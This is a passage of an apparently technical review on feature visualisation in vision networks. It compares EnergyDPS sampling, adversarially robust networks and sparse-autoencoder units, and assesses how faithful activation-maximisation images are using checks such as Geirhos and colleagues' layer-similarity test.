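Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the trouble lies in looking for one best image, even with a good prior. They describe an explanation as a distribution $q$ of images. It should stay close to the natural image distribution $p$ but give the unit an average activation of at least $m$. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$. This is the average of $\log q(x) - \log p(x)$ over images drawn from $q$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as $q$ favours images that are rare under $p$. The closest distribution that meets the requirement is

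$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[e^{\beta s(x)}\big].$$

This makes exciting images more probable, and the tilt $\beta$ sets how much more. To see why it is the best choice, note that every $q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_q[s] = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_\beta) - \log Z(\beta).$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $q = q_\beta$, so no other distribution with the same average activation is as close to $p$.

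Ordinary activation maximisation fits this scheme, because the image that maximises $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$ also maximises $e^{s(x)} e^{-\lambda R(x)}$. That image is the mode, or most probable point, of a distribution in which $e^{-\lambda R(x)}$ stands in for the natural image distribution. With many dimensions, the mode can be very unlike typical samples from the distribution.

A simple case shows the size of the difference. Let $p$ be $N(0, I)$, so that each of the $d = 150{,}528$ values of a 224-by-224 colour image varies independently around zero with variance 1. Let the unit be $s(x) = w \cdot x$ with $|w| = 1$, and let $\beta = 4$. Then

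$$p(x)\, e^{4 w \cdot x} \;\propto\; e^{-|x|^2/2 + 4 w \cdot x} \;\propto\; e^{-|x - 4w|^2/2}.$$

The tilt moves the centre of the distribution from 0 to $4w$ without changing its spread. The mode is $4w$, which has length 4 and an activation of $w \cdot 4w = 4$. Activation maximisation with a penalty of $|x|^2/8$ returns this image. A sample is $4w$ plus independent noise in every value. Its average activation is also 4, but its average squared length is $150{,}528 + 16 = 150{,}544$, or $388^2$. Nearly every sample has a length within a few units of 388.

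The mode is therefore about a hundredth as long as a typical sample, though both excite the unit equally on average. Zhou and colleagues prove that, without the tilt, the probability of a sample having less than half the typical length is at most $e^{-9d/64}$, which here is $e^{-21{,}168}$. Small random errors in the search do not make the result typical, because they only move it around near the mode.

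A learned prior narrows this gap but does not close it. If the 4,096 numbers in a DGN-AM code followed the same kind of distribution, the mode would still have length 4, while typical codes would have length about 64.

The calculation proves that the mode is atypical, but an atypical image can still accurately show what the unit responds to. In this example, the mode does so better than a sample, because it shows only $w$. A single sample would look like static, with the pattern far too faint to see, and you would have to average about 9,400 samples before the remaining noise was as weak as the pattern. The argument against the mode therefore also depends on the assumption that the unit behaves differently around the mode than around typical images. This is false for a weighted sum of pixels and may well be true for a deep network, but it has to be shown for the network in question.

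Zhou and colleagues apply the same reasoning to selecting dataset examples, which keeps only images above some activation threshold. To reach an average of 4 in the Gaussian case, the threshold has to be about 3.76. The resulting distribution diverges from $p$ by about 9.4, compared with 8 for the tilted one. It is also more sensitive to the exact threshold, since raising it slightly removes some images entirely.

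### How EnergyDPS works

Zhou and colleagues sample from $q_\beta$ using a diffusion model that generates images without a prompt, so the search is not limited to what words can describe. Their method, EnergyDPS, changes the usual step-by-step denoising.

1. Start with an image $x_N$ of pure random noise.
2. At step $i$, let the diffusion model estimate the score $\hat{u}_i$, the direction in which the noisy image $x_i$ would become more probable. Use it to predict the finished image, $$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_i + (1 - \bar{\alpha}_i)\,\hat{u}_i}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_i}},$$ where $\bar{\alpha}_i$ is near 0 when the image is almost all noise and near 1 when it is almost finished.
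3. Take the diffusion model's normal step. This combines $x_i$ with $\hat{x}_0$ and adds a little fresh noise, which gives a slightly cleaner image $x'_{i-1}$.
4. Pass the predicted image $\hat{x}_0$ through the network under study and compute how the activation would change with each value of $x_i$. Add this gradient to the result: $$x_{i-1} = x'_{i-1} + \zeta_i\, \beta\, \nabla_{x_i} s(\hat{x}_0),$$ where $\zeta_i$ is a step size.
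5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise remains. A new starting image gives a new sample.

The unit's activation is calculated on the predicted image because the network under study was trained on clean images, so its response to heavy noise would mean little.

The samples follow $q_\beta$ only approximately. The same noisy image could come from many finished images, and an exact method would average $e^{\beta s}$ over all of them. EnergyDPS instead uses the activation of a single predicted image. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this approximation, but the alternative they discuss would require training an extra network for every feature and every value of $\beta$, which is impractical for thousands of features. They also switch off the guidance whenever the activation exceeds a set cap, which is another departure from $q_\beta$.

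### The test on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, an image network trained without labels. The units they studied were features of a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, attached to one middle layer. They compared the method with DiffExplainer and MACO on 100 randomly chosen features that reach high activations. They tuned each method to activate a feature about as strongly as its top four dataset examples do, so that no method could look better merely by activating the feature less.

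QualiCLIP and NRQM in the table are automatic measures of image quality. For the interpretability scores, four people and two AI models looked at sets of four images without being told which method had produced them. They described what the images in each set had in common and rated how clear the common feature was from 1 to 4.

| Measure | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 16.51 | 15.34 | 16.20 |
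| QualiCLIP | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| NRQM | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Interpretability, human raters | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| Interpretability, GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Interpretability, Gemini | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All four people gave EnergyDPS a higher average than MACO, but the margins varied widely. One person's averages were 2.90 for EnergyDPS and 2.77 for MACO, while another's were 3.57 and 1.02. The unweighted average of the four people's scores is 2.88 for EnergyDPS and 2.02 for MACO, slightly different from the reported means. The study is a preprint, and the ratings cover only one layer. On a deeper layer, where the researchers measured only image quality, both methods had a QualiCLIP score of 0.43.

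The ratings also measure only how clearly four images share a concept, and nobody checked whether the feature responds to that concept. A test with a different prior shows this weakness most clearly. Zhou and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with one trained only on faces, a poor source of images for randomly chosen features, and visualised the same 100 features. The QualiCLIP score fell to 0.48, but this was still better than the 0.42 for MACO, which has no learned prior.

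Two further experiments show that very different images can produce similar activations. In one, the researchers guided the samples with both a feature and a text prompt about a great white shark. As they increased the influence of the prompt, the images changed greatly, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. In the other, they pulled the samples towards an unrelated reference image, and the samples came to resemble it while the activation stayed roughly the same. Zhou and colleagues take this as a warning against mixing other goals into an explanation. It also supports the objection to learned priors, because any content that the activation doesn't determine must come from the prior.

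The results depend on the choice of unit as well as the prior. GPT-5.4 gave EnergyDPS images for 100 random neurons an average rating of 2.24, compared with 2.90 for the autoencoder features. The sampler and the prior were the same, so the difference must come from the units, and sampling evidently does not make every unit readable.

The comparison with MACO cannot show that sampling caused the improvement, because EnergyDPS also has a learned prior, which MACO lacks. A fair test of sampling would need a third method that maximises under the same diffusion prior. PPGN's advantage over DGN-AM is ambiguous for the same reason, since PPGN both improved the prior and added noise. The MACO baseline may also have been weak. Zhou and colleagues describe their version as optimising pixels directly, whereas the original fixes the strength of each frequency and optimises only the phases.

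DiffExplainer has a learned prior, but its poor ratings suggest that such a prior is not enough when the search has to go through a prompt. DEXTER, which allows only real words, did even worse in the one case shown, reaching an activation of 1.4 on a feature that the other methods drove to about 15. Many internal features may have no short description in words, which would explain why prompts work better for class outputs.

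### Repair or replacement

There is a good case for calling sampling a repair of activation maximisation. Both methods follow the gradient of the same activation and need a prior, and in simple cases they differ only in the amount of noise. For the Gaussian example, take many small steps of size $\epsilon$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,(4w - x_t) + \tau \sqrt{2\epsilon}\; z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is fresh random noise with variance 1 in every value. With $\tau = 0$, this is penalised activation maximisation and ends at the mode, with length 4. With $\tau = 0.1$, it produces images with a length of about 39, and with $\tau = 1$ it samples from $q_\beta$, with a length of about 388. The average activation is 4 in all three cases. A defender of the method can fairly say that the original search lacked only noise and a better prior.

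The case for calling sampling a replacement for maximising rests on its result, which is a collection of images, none of them the best, at an activation level the researcher chooses. The noise is part of the method's definition because only $\tau = 1$ gives the intended distribution. Under the limit set earlier for regularisation, a success of sampling counts against maximising. There is still little evidence of such a success, since no comparison has kept the prior fixed.

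The two answers also differ in what a researcher can learn from them. Zhou and colleagues show samples for a tennis-related feature at several activation levels. At low levels, the samples contained green courts and painted lines, often without a ball. At high levels, they always contained a ball, and the surroundings varied more. A maximum would probably have shown the ball without revealing that a court alone also activates the feature. However, their main test used only activations near those of the top dataset examples, so it provides little evidence about the moderate responses that make up most of a unit's activity.

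Even a perfect sampler would be limited by its prior. Zhou and colleagues accept that a natural-image prior may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns that influence the network. If a network relies on non-robust features, samples from a diffusion model may omit them or include them in a form people can't see.

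## Changing the network instead of the search

The repairs described so far do not change the network's weights. Another approach trains the network differently, then runs plain gradient ascent on it, without penalties or priors. If the pictures become readable, maximisation alone cannot have caused the noise.

### Training against the worst small change

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that give a low average loss $\mathcal{L}_\theta(x, y)$, a measure of the network's error on an image $x$ with label $y$. Adversarial training minimises the loss that remains after an adversary has made the most damaging change it is allowed to make to each image:

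$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x + \delta, y)\Big].$$

$\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes, for example all those of length at most $\epsilon$. The inner maximum has no formula for a deep network, so training approximates it with a short search. For each photograph, the search takes a few steps up the gradient of the loss, bringing the image back within $\epsilon$ of the original whenever a step takes it further away. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

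A linear classifier with labels $y = \pm 1$ shows the effect. Its loss $\ell(y\, w \cdot x)$ falls as the score agrees more strongly with the label. The worst change of length $\epsilon$ points directly against the weights, so the inner maximum is

$$\ell\big(y\, w \cdot x - \epsilon |w|\big).$$

Suppose the classifier relies on a single pattern $u$ of length 1, with $w = a u$, and $y\, u \cdot x$ averages $m$ over the photographs. The quantity inside $\ell$ then averages $a(m - \epsilon)$. If $m < \epsilon$, any positive $a$ makes this average negative, and with the usual convex losses the best choice is $a = 0$. Ordinary training would use the pattern for any $m$ above zero. Adversarial training therefore discards faint patterns even if they predict the label. These are the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

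### A plain search on a robust network

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks this way on ImageNet and Restricted ImageNet, with $\epsilon = 3$ and pixel values from 0 to 1. A change of length 3, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, alters each value by about 2 steps on a 0-to-255 brightness scale.

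Engstrom and colleagues then maximised individual neurons in the layer just before the class scores, taking 200 gradient steps with no penalty, blur or random shift. On the robust network, a neuron produced the same recognisable pattern whether the search started from noise or from an unrelated photograph. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the result often looked like the starting image or contained abstract patterns that were hard to make out. They also tried an ordinary VGG16, an older network known for clearer visualisations. Even with random shifts and rotations, its pictures were harder to read than those from the robust network without them.

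They judged all this by eye. As a check, they looked at the test photographs that activate the same neurons most strongly and found the same concepts there, which suggests that the concepts were not artefacts of the search.

A second experiment shows that robust training affects more than tiny changes to an image. It altered one photograph until the layer's activations approached those of another, with a limit on how far the image could change. A small change was enough in the ordinary network, but the robust network required one much larger than the distance of 3 used in training. This matters for visualisation because the search usually ends far from its starting point.

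Much the same team used robust classifiers to generate pictures in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019). They started from random images with the same average and covariance as a category's photographs, then followed the gradient towards that category. The starting images therefore already contained the category's typical colours and layout, which is a mild prior. On ImageNet, the pictures had an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading generative model of the time. This score is high when a separate classifier confidently assigns the pictures to a wide range of categories. But their FID, which measures distance from real photographs, was 36.0, far worse than BigGAN's 7.4. The team explains that the pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to make other networks confident too, so the high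 Inception Score is weak evidence of realism.

Robust training doesn't guarantee that a network will use the object to classify an image. The same team found that robust classifiers trained only to tell horses from zebras could rely on the background. A visualisation of such a network should show the background, even if the result looks disappointing.

### Why the gradients become readable

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a geometric explanation. They treat photographs as points on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all images. A small change to a photograph has a part that runs along the surface, towards other plausible images, and a part that leaves it.

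Let $f$ be one of the network's outputs, and add weak random noise $u$ of equal strength in every direction. The output changes by about $\nabla f \cdot u$, so

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u) - f(x))^2\big]} \approx \frac{|\nabla_{\text{off}} f(x)|^2}{|\nabla f(x)|^2},$$

where "off" marks the part that leaves the surface. A network therefore ignores changes that leave the surface exactly when its gradient runs along the surface. This would rarely happen by chance. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate that the photographs in a CIFAR-10 category vary in about 20 dimensions out of 3,072. A gradient in a random direction would have only about 0.7% of its squared length along such a surface.

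Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, so it is not obvious why it should favour the surface. Srinivas and colleagues consider a simple version that adds $\lambda |\nabla f|^2$ to the loss. This penalty is the sum of a part along the surface and a part off it. The network has to respond to some changes along the surface to tell photographs apart, so reducing that part lowers accuracy. Training can reduce the off-surface part without lowering accuracy on the training photographs. Srinivas and colleagues also prove that the gradient of an ideal classifier highlights only the parts of the image that carry information about the label, which excludes any background unrelated to it.

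To test the explanation, they trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training at increasing strengths, and used an autoencoder to estimate the surface. With little or no robust training, the networks responded more to changes off the surface than to changes along it. Stronger training reduced the response off the surface and at first left the response along it almost unchanged. Beyond a certain strength, both responses fell and accuracy dropped steeply.

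They also compared each network's gradients with those of a diffusion model, whose gradients point towards more probable images of the category. The two sets of gradients were most similar at intermediate strengths, where the networks were still accurate, so making a network more robust does not always improve visualisation.

The explanation is incomplete because, as Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge, they have no proof that robust training must reduce sensitivity off the surface. They also measured gradients at photographs, while much of a search from noise takes place away from photographs.

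An ordinary network's gradients may reveal even less about how it classifies. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites Srinivas and Fleuret's 2021 result that an ordinary classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. The paper adds that robust classifiers resist such manipulation.

One way to change the network is to add the same function $g(x)$ to every raw class score. The class probabilities stay the same for every image, but the gradient of each raw score changes by $\nabla g(x)$, so a search on that score may end up following $g$. Adversarial training doesn't prevent this change, because the probabilities for altered images also stay the same. Maximising the logarithm of the probability prevents it, because $g$ cancels out.

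### Newer networks and transformers

Salvatore and colleagues found that robust training often fails to make the pictures readable. They tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks, starting from random noise and changing the image until the network gave a category a probability above 90%. They measured robustness as the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly when a set of strong attacks can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. They also estimated the effective dimension of the images found for each category, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which those images vary. It is about 10 for real photographs.

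| Robust accuracy | Categories with recognisable images | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | About 3,060 |
| 43.21% | None | 1,397 to 3,016 |
| 60.04% | Dog, horse | 307 and 289 for these two |
| 71.07% | Horse, dog, deer | 140, 133 and 80 for these three |

Even the network with 71.07% robust accuracy gave recognisable images for only three of the ten categories. On ImageNet, the more robust networks began to produce recognisable textures and parts of objects.

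The search stopped as soon as it reached 90% confidence, so these images are not maxima. For an ordinary network, the search hardly had to change the starting noise, so the picture is mostly that noise. For the robust networks, 90% is an unusually high target, because they typically give 60% to 70% to photographs that they classify correctly. Some of the strangeness may therefore come from pushing them beyond their normal range. The images are also only 32 pixels wide, which makes the results hard to compare with those of Engstrom and colleagues.

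Ordinary transformers behave like ordinary convolutional networks in this test. Salvatore and colleagues searched for images that CLIP ViT-B/32, a transformer version of CLIP, scores as matching a caption. They required a similarity of 0.6, about twice what photographs usually reach with a simple caption. The resulting images looked like noise, both for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

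Robust training helps with CLIP too. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) applied adversarial training to CLIP models already trained in the ordinary way. In a plain search for an image matching a caption, the ordinary models mainly produced noise, while the robust ones, which use a convolutional design called ConvNeXt, produced clearly recognisable subjects. Optimising several altered copies of the image together gave meaningful pictures even with ordinary CLIP, but robust CLIP still gave clearly better ones, so changing the search and changing the network can complement each other.

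The study also included a robust version of DINO, a transformer trained without labels. The task was to reconstruct a photograph from the activations it produced in the network. The reconstructions showed the photograph's content but often had a pattern of square patches, probably because the transformer cuts its input into patches. This is encouraging for transformers, but matching many activations constrains an image far more than maximising one unit does. Researchers already use the gradients of robust transformers. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses a robust XCiT-S12 alongside a robust ResNet-50 to measure which changes to an image people would find meaningful.

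### What the robust networks show about maximising

Engstrom and colleagues used the same search on two ResNet-50 networks that had the same architecture and data and differed only in training. The search produced noise on one network but not on the robust one, so maximising does not always lead to noise. The argument from recurrence lacked a controlled comparison like this, and the result counts against the claim that maximisation itself is to blame.

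This result also suggests that repairing the search alone may not be enough. The search produced noise on the ordinary network because noise activates that network, and Engstrom and colleagues share the worry that regularising the search may suppress useful features.

Robust training arguably moves the prior out of the search rather than removing it. Engstrom and colleagues call robustness a prior, since they choose $\Delta$ to contain changes that people don't notice. Adversarial training also runs a search like activation maximisation at every step and teaches the network not to respond to what that search finds, so it is less surprising that a later search finds something else. But unlike a prior in the search, which affects only the picture, a prior in the training changes the network, so the picture can be readable and still show what excites that network.

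Robust networks give readable maxima, which removes one reason to distrust the picture. The other objection to the method, that an extreme input may be a poor guide to ordinary ones, still applies, so researchers have to check the picture against moderate activations.

### Are adversarial patterns defects or features?

Researchers still disagree about whether adversarial patterns are real regularities in the data that people can't see, or accidental defects in how the network responds to inputs unlike its training data. What the noise shows about an ordinary network depends on the answer.

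The best evidence that attacks exploit features is still the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which networks trained on images that looked mislabelled learned to classify ordinary photographs. Nakkiran showed that attacks can exploit defects too. He searched for changes that fool one network but not others trained in the same way, and the changes he found hardly transferred to other networks or helped new ones learn. He had to add a special term to the objective to find them, which suggests that ordinary attacks mostly find features.

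Several other findings fit both views. Adversarial examples often fool more than one network, perhaps because the networks learned the same features, or because similar training led them to make the same mistakes. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, as expected if it removes useful features, but any strong constraint on a network might also lower it.

Another explanation for the defects is that a layer may store its features in overlapping directions, which an attacker could exploit. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found that small networks that packed in more features were easier to attack. This is only a correlation, and networks with more features may give the attacker more to use. Huang and colleagues found in the same year that deep, narrow networks were more robust than wide, shallow ones. Some researchers take this as evidence against the explanation, because narrow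 layers should have more overlap, but others dispute that the explanation predicts this.

The studies of robust networks don't settle the question either. Srinivas and colleagues found that ordinary networks respond strongly to changes off the surface of photographs, but this may not be a defect. They estimated that surface with an autoencoder, which tends to lose fine detail when it compresses images, so their estimate may leave out faint patterns that real photographs contain. The CLIP result is stronger evidence for defects in unregularised visualisations. No photographs correspond to a string of random letters, yet the search reached the same high similarity for it as for "a photo of a bedroom", so a high activation doesn't show that the network has learned anything about the target.

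Both kinds of pattern probably contribute to the noise, and both belong to the network.

### The cost of a robust network

Robust networks usually classify ordinary images less accurately than standard ones. In experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, robust training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs from 76.13% to 57.90%, and on the easier Restricted ImageNet from 98.01% to 92.39%. The ImageNet model that Santurkar and colleagues used to generate pictures was only 45% accurate.

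Robust training reduces accuracy less in some later work. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained against smaller changes, which stays highly accurate and can still be used to generate images. On some tasks, robust training improves accuracy. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* reports that accuracy on NIGHTS, a test of which of two images people find more similar to a third, rose from 87.2% for ordinary CLIP to 92.3% for the best robust version with the same ConvNeXt design. But the robust models were less accurate at classifying images on ImageNet and 13 other datasets.

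A robust network would be a different model even if it were equally accurate. The same paper cites evidence that robust networks rely more on shape and less on texture than ordinary ones. A visualisation from a robust network might therefore show a gorilla's outline when the ordinary network mainly uses the animal's fur.

This problem disappears if the robust network is the one people use. Otherwise, it helps if the two networks respond similarly to ordinary photographs, which is easy to measure. FARE, one of the methods for making CLIP robust, is meant to achieve this by keeping the model's activations close to the original ones during adversarial training.

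### Choosing different units

Sparse autoencoder features offer a way to change what the search maximises without retraining the network. The picture then still describes the original model, which is an advantage over robust training. But the new unit depends on the same earlier layers. In Flovik's autoencoder, each feature is a weighted sum of the 512 activations in a late layer of ResNet-18, plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to the image is therefore

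$$\nabla_x \phi(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{512} v_j \nabla_x h_j(x),$$

where $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $v_j$ its weight in the feature $\phi$. If the neurons' gradients are full of fine-grained noise, the feature's gradient will be too, unless the noise happens to cancel. A better unit can separate concepts that share a neuron, but nothing in the autoencoder's training rewards it for removing non-robust patterns.

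The measurements so far fit this expectation. In the Stable Diffusion and EnergyDPS results, autoencoder features gave more readable pictures than raw channels or neurons, but those searches used regularisers or a learned prior. Flovik's search did too, and he reports no comparison with neurons or with an unregularised search. None of these studies shows that autoencoder features make a plain search work.

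Robust training and better units may therefore fix different problems. To compare them directly, researchers could run the same plain search on neurons and autoencoder features, in both an ordinary and a robust network, then ask people to match the resulting pictures to photographs that strongly activate each unit.

Flovik has evidence, independent of the pictures, that his features matter to the network. When he weakened the final-layer weights associated with a "church" feature, accuracy fell almost to zero on churches but changed little on the other categories. Strengthening the weights for the golf-ball feature changed the network's classification of a photograph containing both from "church" to "golf ball".

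## Whether visualisations are processed like natural images

A visualisation can be easy to read and still excite a unit in a way that no photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues propose a check for this in *Don't trust your eyes* (ICML 2024). They argue that if a picture explains how a network recognises cats, the network should process it much as it processes photographs of cats, with similar activations at each layer.

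### How the check works

They applied the check to class outputs of Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet. Each output is trained to detect a known class, so they knew which photographs to compare with its visualisation.

1. Choose ten ImageNet classes at random and make ten visualisations of each class output, using the method of Olah and colleagues.
2. Run these and real photographs through the network, leaving out photographs that it misclassifies. Record the activations in each of 138 layers and sub-layers.
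3. In each layer, compute the Spearman correlation between the activations for a visualisation and those for a photograph of the same class. This means ranking the $n$ activations for each image by size and comparing the ranks. If $d_k$ is the difference between the two ranks of activation $k$, and no values are tied, the correlation is $$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$
4. Do the same for pairs of photographs from one class and for pairs from different classes.

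Comparing all the photographs in the 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the analysis used only a sample of the pairs.

The last step puts the result on a common scale. Let $V$ be the average correlation between visualisations and photographs of their class, $S$ the average for two photographs of the same class, and $D$ the average for photographs of different classes. The score is

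$$\frac{V - D}{S - D}.$$

The score is 1 if a visualisation resembles the class's photographs as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. If $S = 0.30$ and $D = 0.20$ in some layer, a visualisation with $V = 0.22$ scores 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2, and one with $V = 0.15$ scores −0.5.

The scale magnifies small differences when $S$ and $D$ are close. If $S$ were 0.22 instead of 0.30, the visualisation with $V = 0.22$ would score 1. Geirhos and colleagues dropped the few layers in which $S$ and $D$ differed by less than 0.01 and smoothed the scores over seven neighbouring layers.

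### The result

The scores stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, gave the same result.

The rise in similarity near the end of the network is only weak evidence that visualisations are processed like natural images. The last layers feed directly into the class output, so a search that raises this output has to produce some of the right activations there. Geirhos and colleagues add that similar activations in late layers may have arisen in different ways.

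They also tested whether the visualisations score badly only because they are unlike the training data, by recomputing the photograph comparisons on two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has newer photographs of the same classes, on which standard networks are 10 to 15% less accurate, and NINCO has photographs of things that belong to no ImageNet class. In both collections, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than visualisations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

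This rules out a modest difference from the training data as the explanation. But both collections consist of photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that visualisations may be further from the training data than NINCO is. Paintings of the same classes would be a better control, since they show the right objects in unusual colours and textures.

### What a low score shows

A low score in the early layers may be harmless. These layers respond to colours, edges and textures, and a picture can have the wrong colours but still show the right object. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but the low scores continue into layers that Olah and colleagues describe as detecting parts of objects. In those layers, a good picture of a cat should activate detectors for paws and ears.

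However, photographs of pizza also score 0, on average, when compared with photographs of cats, even though they are natural images and the network processes them in a natural way. So a score of 0 shows that the visualisation lacks whatever cat photographs have in common in that layer, which is a serious fault in a picture meant to explain "cat". It doesn't show that the network processes the visualisation differently from every photograph.

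*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) offers more direct evidence of separate routes. It describes white canvases with a few optimised marks that an image encoder nevertheless treats as similar to a target. When the researchers gradually blended such an image into a real photograph of the target, the similarity often fell sharply before it recovered. They conclude that the two images reach the target by different routes. This is suggestive, but similarity might also drop halfway through a blend of two real photographs, since that blend is an odd image too.

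The check may also penalise a visualisation for leaving out the background, which isn't necessarily a fault. The usual argument for synthetic images is that they separate the bird from the branch it sits on. Photographs of birds share branches and sky as well as birds, so a picture of a bird alone will miss some of the activations the photographs have in common. Weighting each activation by how much it contributes to the class output, as VITAL can do when it makes an image, would reduce this problem.

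The other is position. The largest layer has 802,816 activations because each channel has one at every position in the image. The correlation compares activations at the same position, so a visualisation with six dog faces may activate the right channels in the wrong places. The dog's position also varies between photographs, which lowers $S$, but photographs rarely have dogs all over. Repeating the check with each channel's average over all positions would show how much of the gap comes from layout.

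### Why passing is not enough

Geirhos and colleagues treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a visualisation. They imagine training data in which every cow stands on grass, and a unit that responds only to the grass. A visualisation of a realistic cow on grass would pass, because the network processes it like the photographs, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

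The background problem gives some reason to doubt that passing is necessary, at least for pictures that isolate one cause. The claim that passing is not sufficient is much safer, because photographs of a class score 1 on average by definition, yet a photograph picked at random from the class explains little about the unit.

Rank correlation also ignores how strong the activations are. If a photograph produces activations of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a visualisation produces 500, 300, 100 and 0, their rank correlation is 1. This version of the check therefore cannot detect extreme activation, which is one of the main reasons to distrust a maximum. Passing the check also doesn't affect the theorem in the same paper, which concerns how little we can learn about the rest of a function from its maximum.

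### A search designed to pass

Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) replied to results that Geirhos and colleagues had released the same year. In *Prototype Generation*, they argue that a better-constrained search produces images, which they call prototypes, that the network does process like natural images.

Their search adjusts pixels directly, because they found that the Fourier coordinates used by Olah and colleagues gave unrepresentative pictures. It first adjusts a random image until the network assigns all classes about the same probability. It then raises the class score while penalising differences between neighbouring pixels and randomly changing the image's scale, angle and position.

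They tested prototypes for 11 classes on ResNet-18 and Inception-V1. They averaged the activations of 100 photographs of a class and computed the Spearman correlation between each image's activations and this average, instead of comparing images in pairs. The table gives the mean over all layers.

| Image compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | Inception-V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
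| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

On the scale of the original check, these means correspond to scores of about 1.4 and 1.6, so the prototypes resembled the class average more than the class's own photographs did. The prototypes did better than the photographs in only 38 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 and 147 of 224 layers of Inception-V1. The reported spreads, 0.05 to 0.07, are about as large as the prototypes' lead.

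Tagade and Rumbelow also measured the sum of the absolute differences between activations, which depends on their strength. By this measure, prototypes were closer to the average than individual photographs were in 55 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 and 150 of 223 layers of Inception-V1. This partly answers the objection that rank correlation ignores extreme activations.

### Is it the same test?

The correlations in the table are not directly comparable with the original ones. Averaging 100 photographs removes much of the detail specific to each, so any image that shares the class's common features will correlate better with the average than with a single photograph. This also raises the figures for the photographs, so the test is not necessarily easier.

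For Pearson correlation, the two effects cancel. Let $v$ be the activations for a visualisation, $a_i$ those for photograph $i$, and $\bar{a}$ their average over $n$ photographs. If the activations have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every photograph, and $\sigma_{\bar{a}}$ is the standard deviation of the average, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{corr}(v, a_i) = \frac{\sigma_{\bar{a}}}{\sigma}\,\mathrm{corr}(v, \bar{a}).$$

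The same factor applies when $v$ comes from a photograph, so it cancels out in the scaled score. With a factor of one half, for example, the ResNet-18 figures of 0.54, 0.50 and 0.41 would become 0.27, 0.25 and 0.205 for pairs of images, and the score would be 1.4 either way. Each photograph also makes up a hundredth of the average it is compared with, which slightly favours the photographs.

With Spearman correlation, the cancellation is only approximate. Many activations are exactly zero for a single photograph, but few are zero in an average of 100, and this might favour a prototype that activates many neurons. So the reply relies on a related test that could be easier, though this isn't clear. Running the original comparison of image pairs on the prototypes would remove the doubt.

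The way Tagade and Rumbelow tuned their search is a bigger concern. They tried 125 combinations of random scaling, rotation and shifting on the goldfish class in ResNet-18, and kept the one with the highest path similarity. Goldfish was not among the 11 test classes, and Inception-V1 was not used in the tuning, so the result isn't just a fit to particular images. But once researchers choose a regulariser by its path similarity, a high score is no longer independent evidence that the picture is faithful.

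Their unscaled results are also a reason for caution about both studies. Prototypes, photographs of the class and photographs of other classes had similar correlations through most of both networks, and the correlations differed clearly only near the end. A high or low scaled score in the earlier layers can therefore reflect only a small difference in correlation.

Comparing both methods on the same measure avoids the question of which test is right. On ResNet-18, the prototypes for "mosquito net", "Alaskan malamute" and "flute" had average correlations of 0.61, 0.53 and 0.54. Images made with the method of Olah and colleagues had 0.33, 0.22 and 0.31, below the 0.41 for photographs of other classes. Both methods maximise a class score, so these results suggest, though from only three examples, that the older images fail because of how the search is constrained and not because it maximises.

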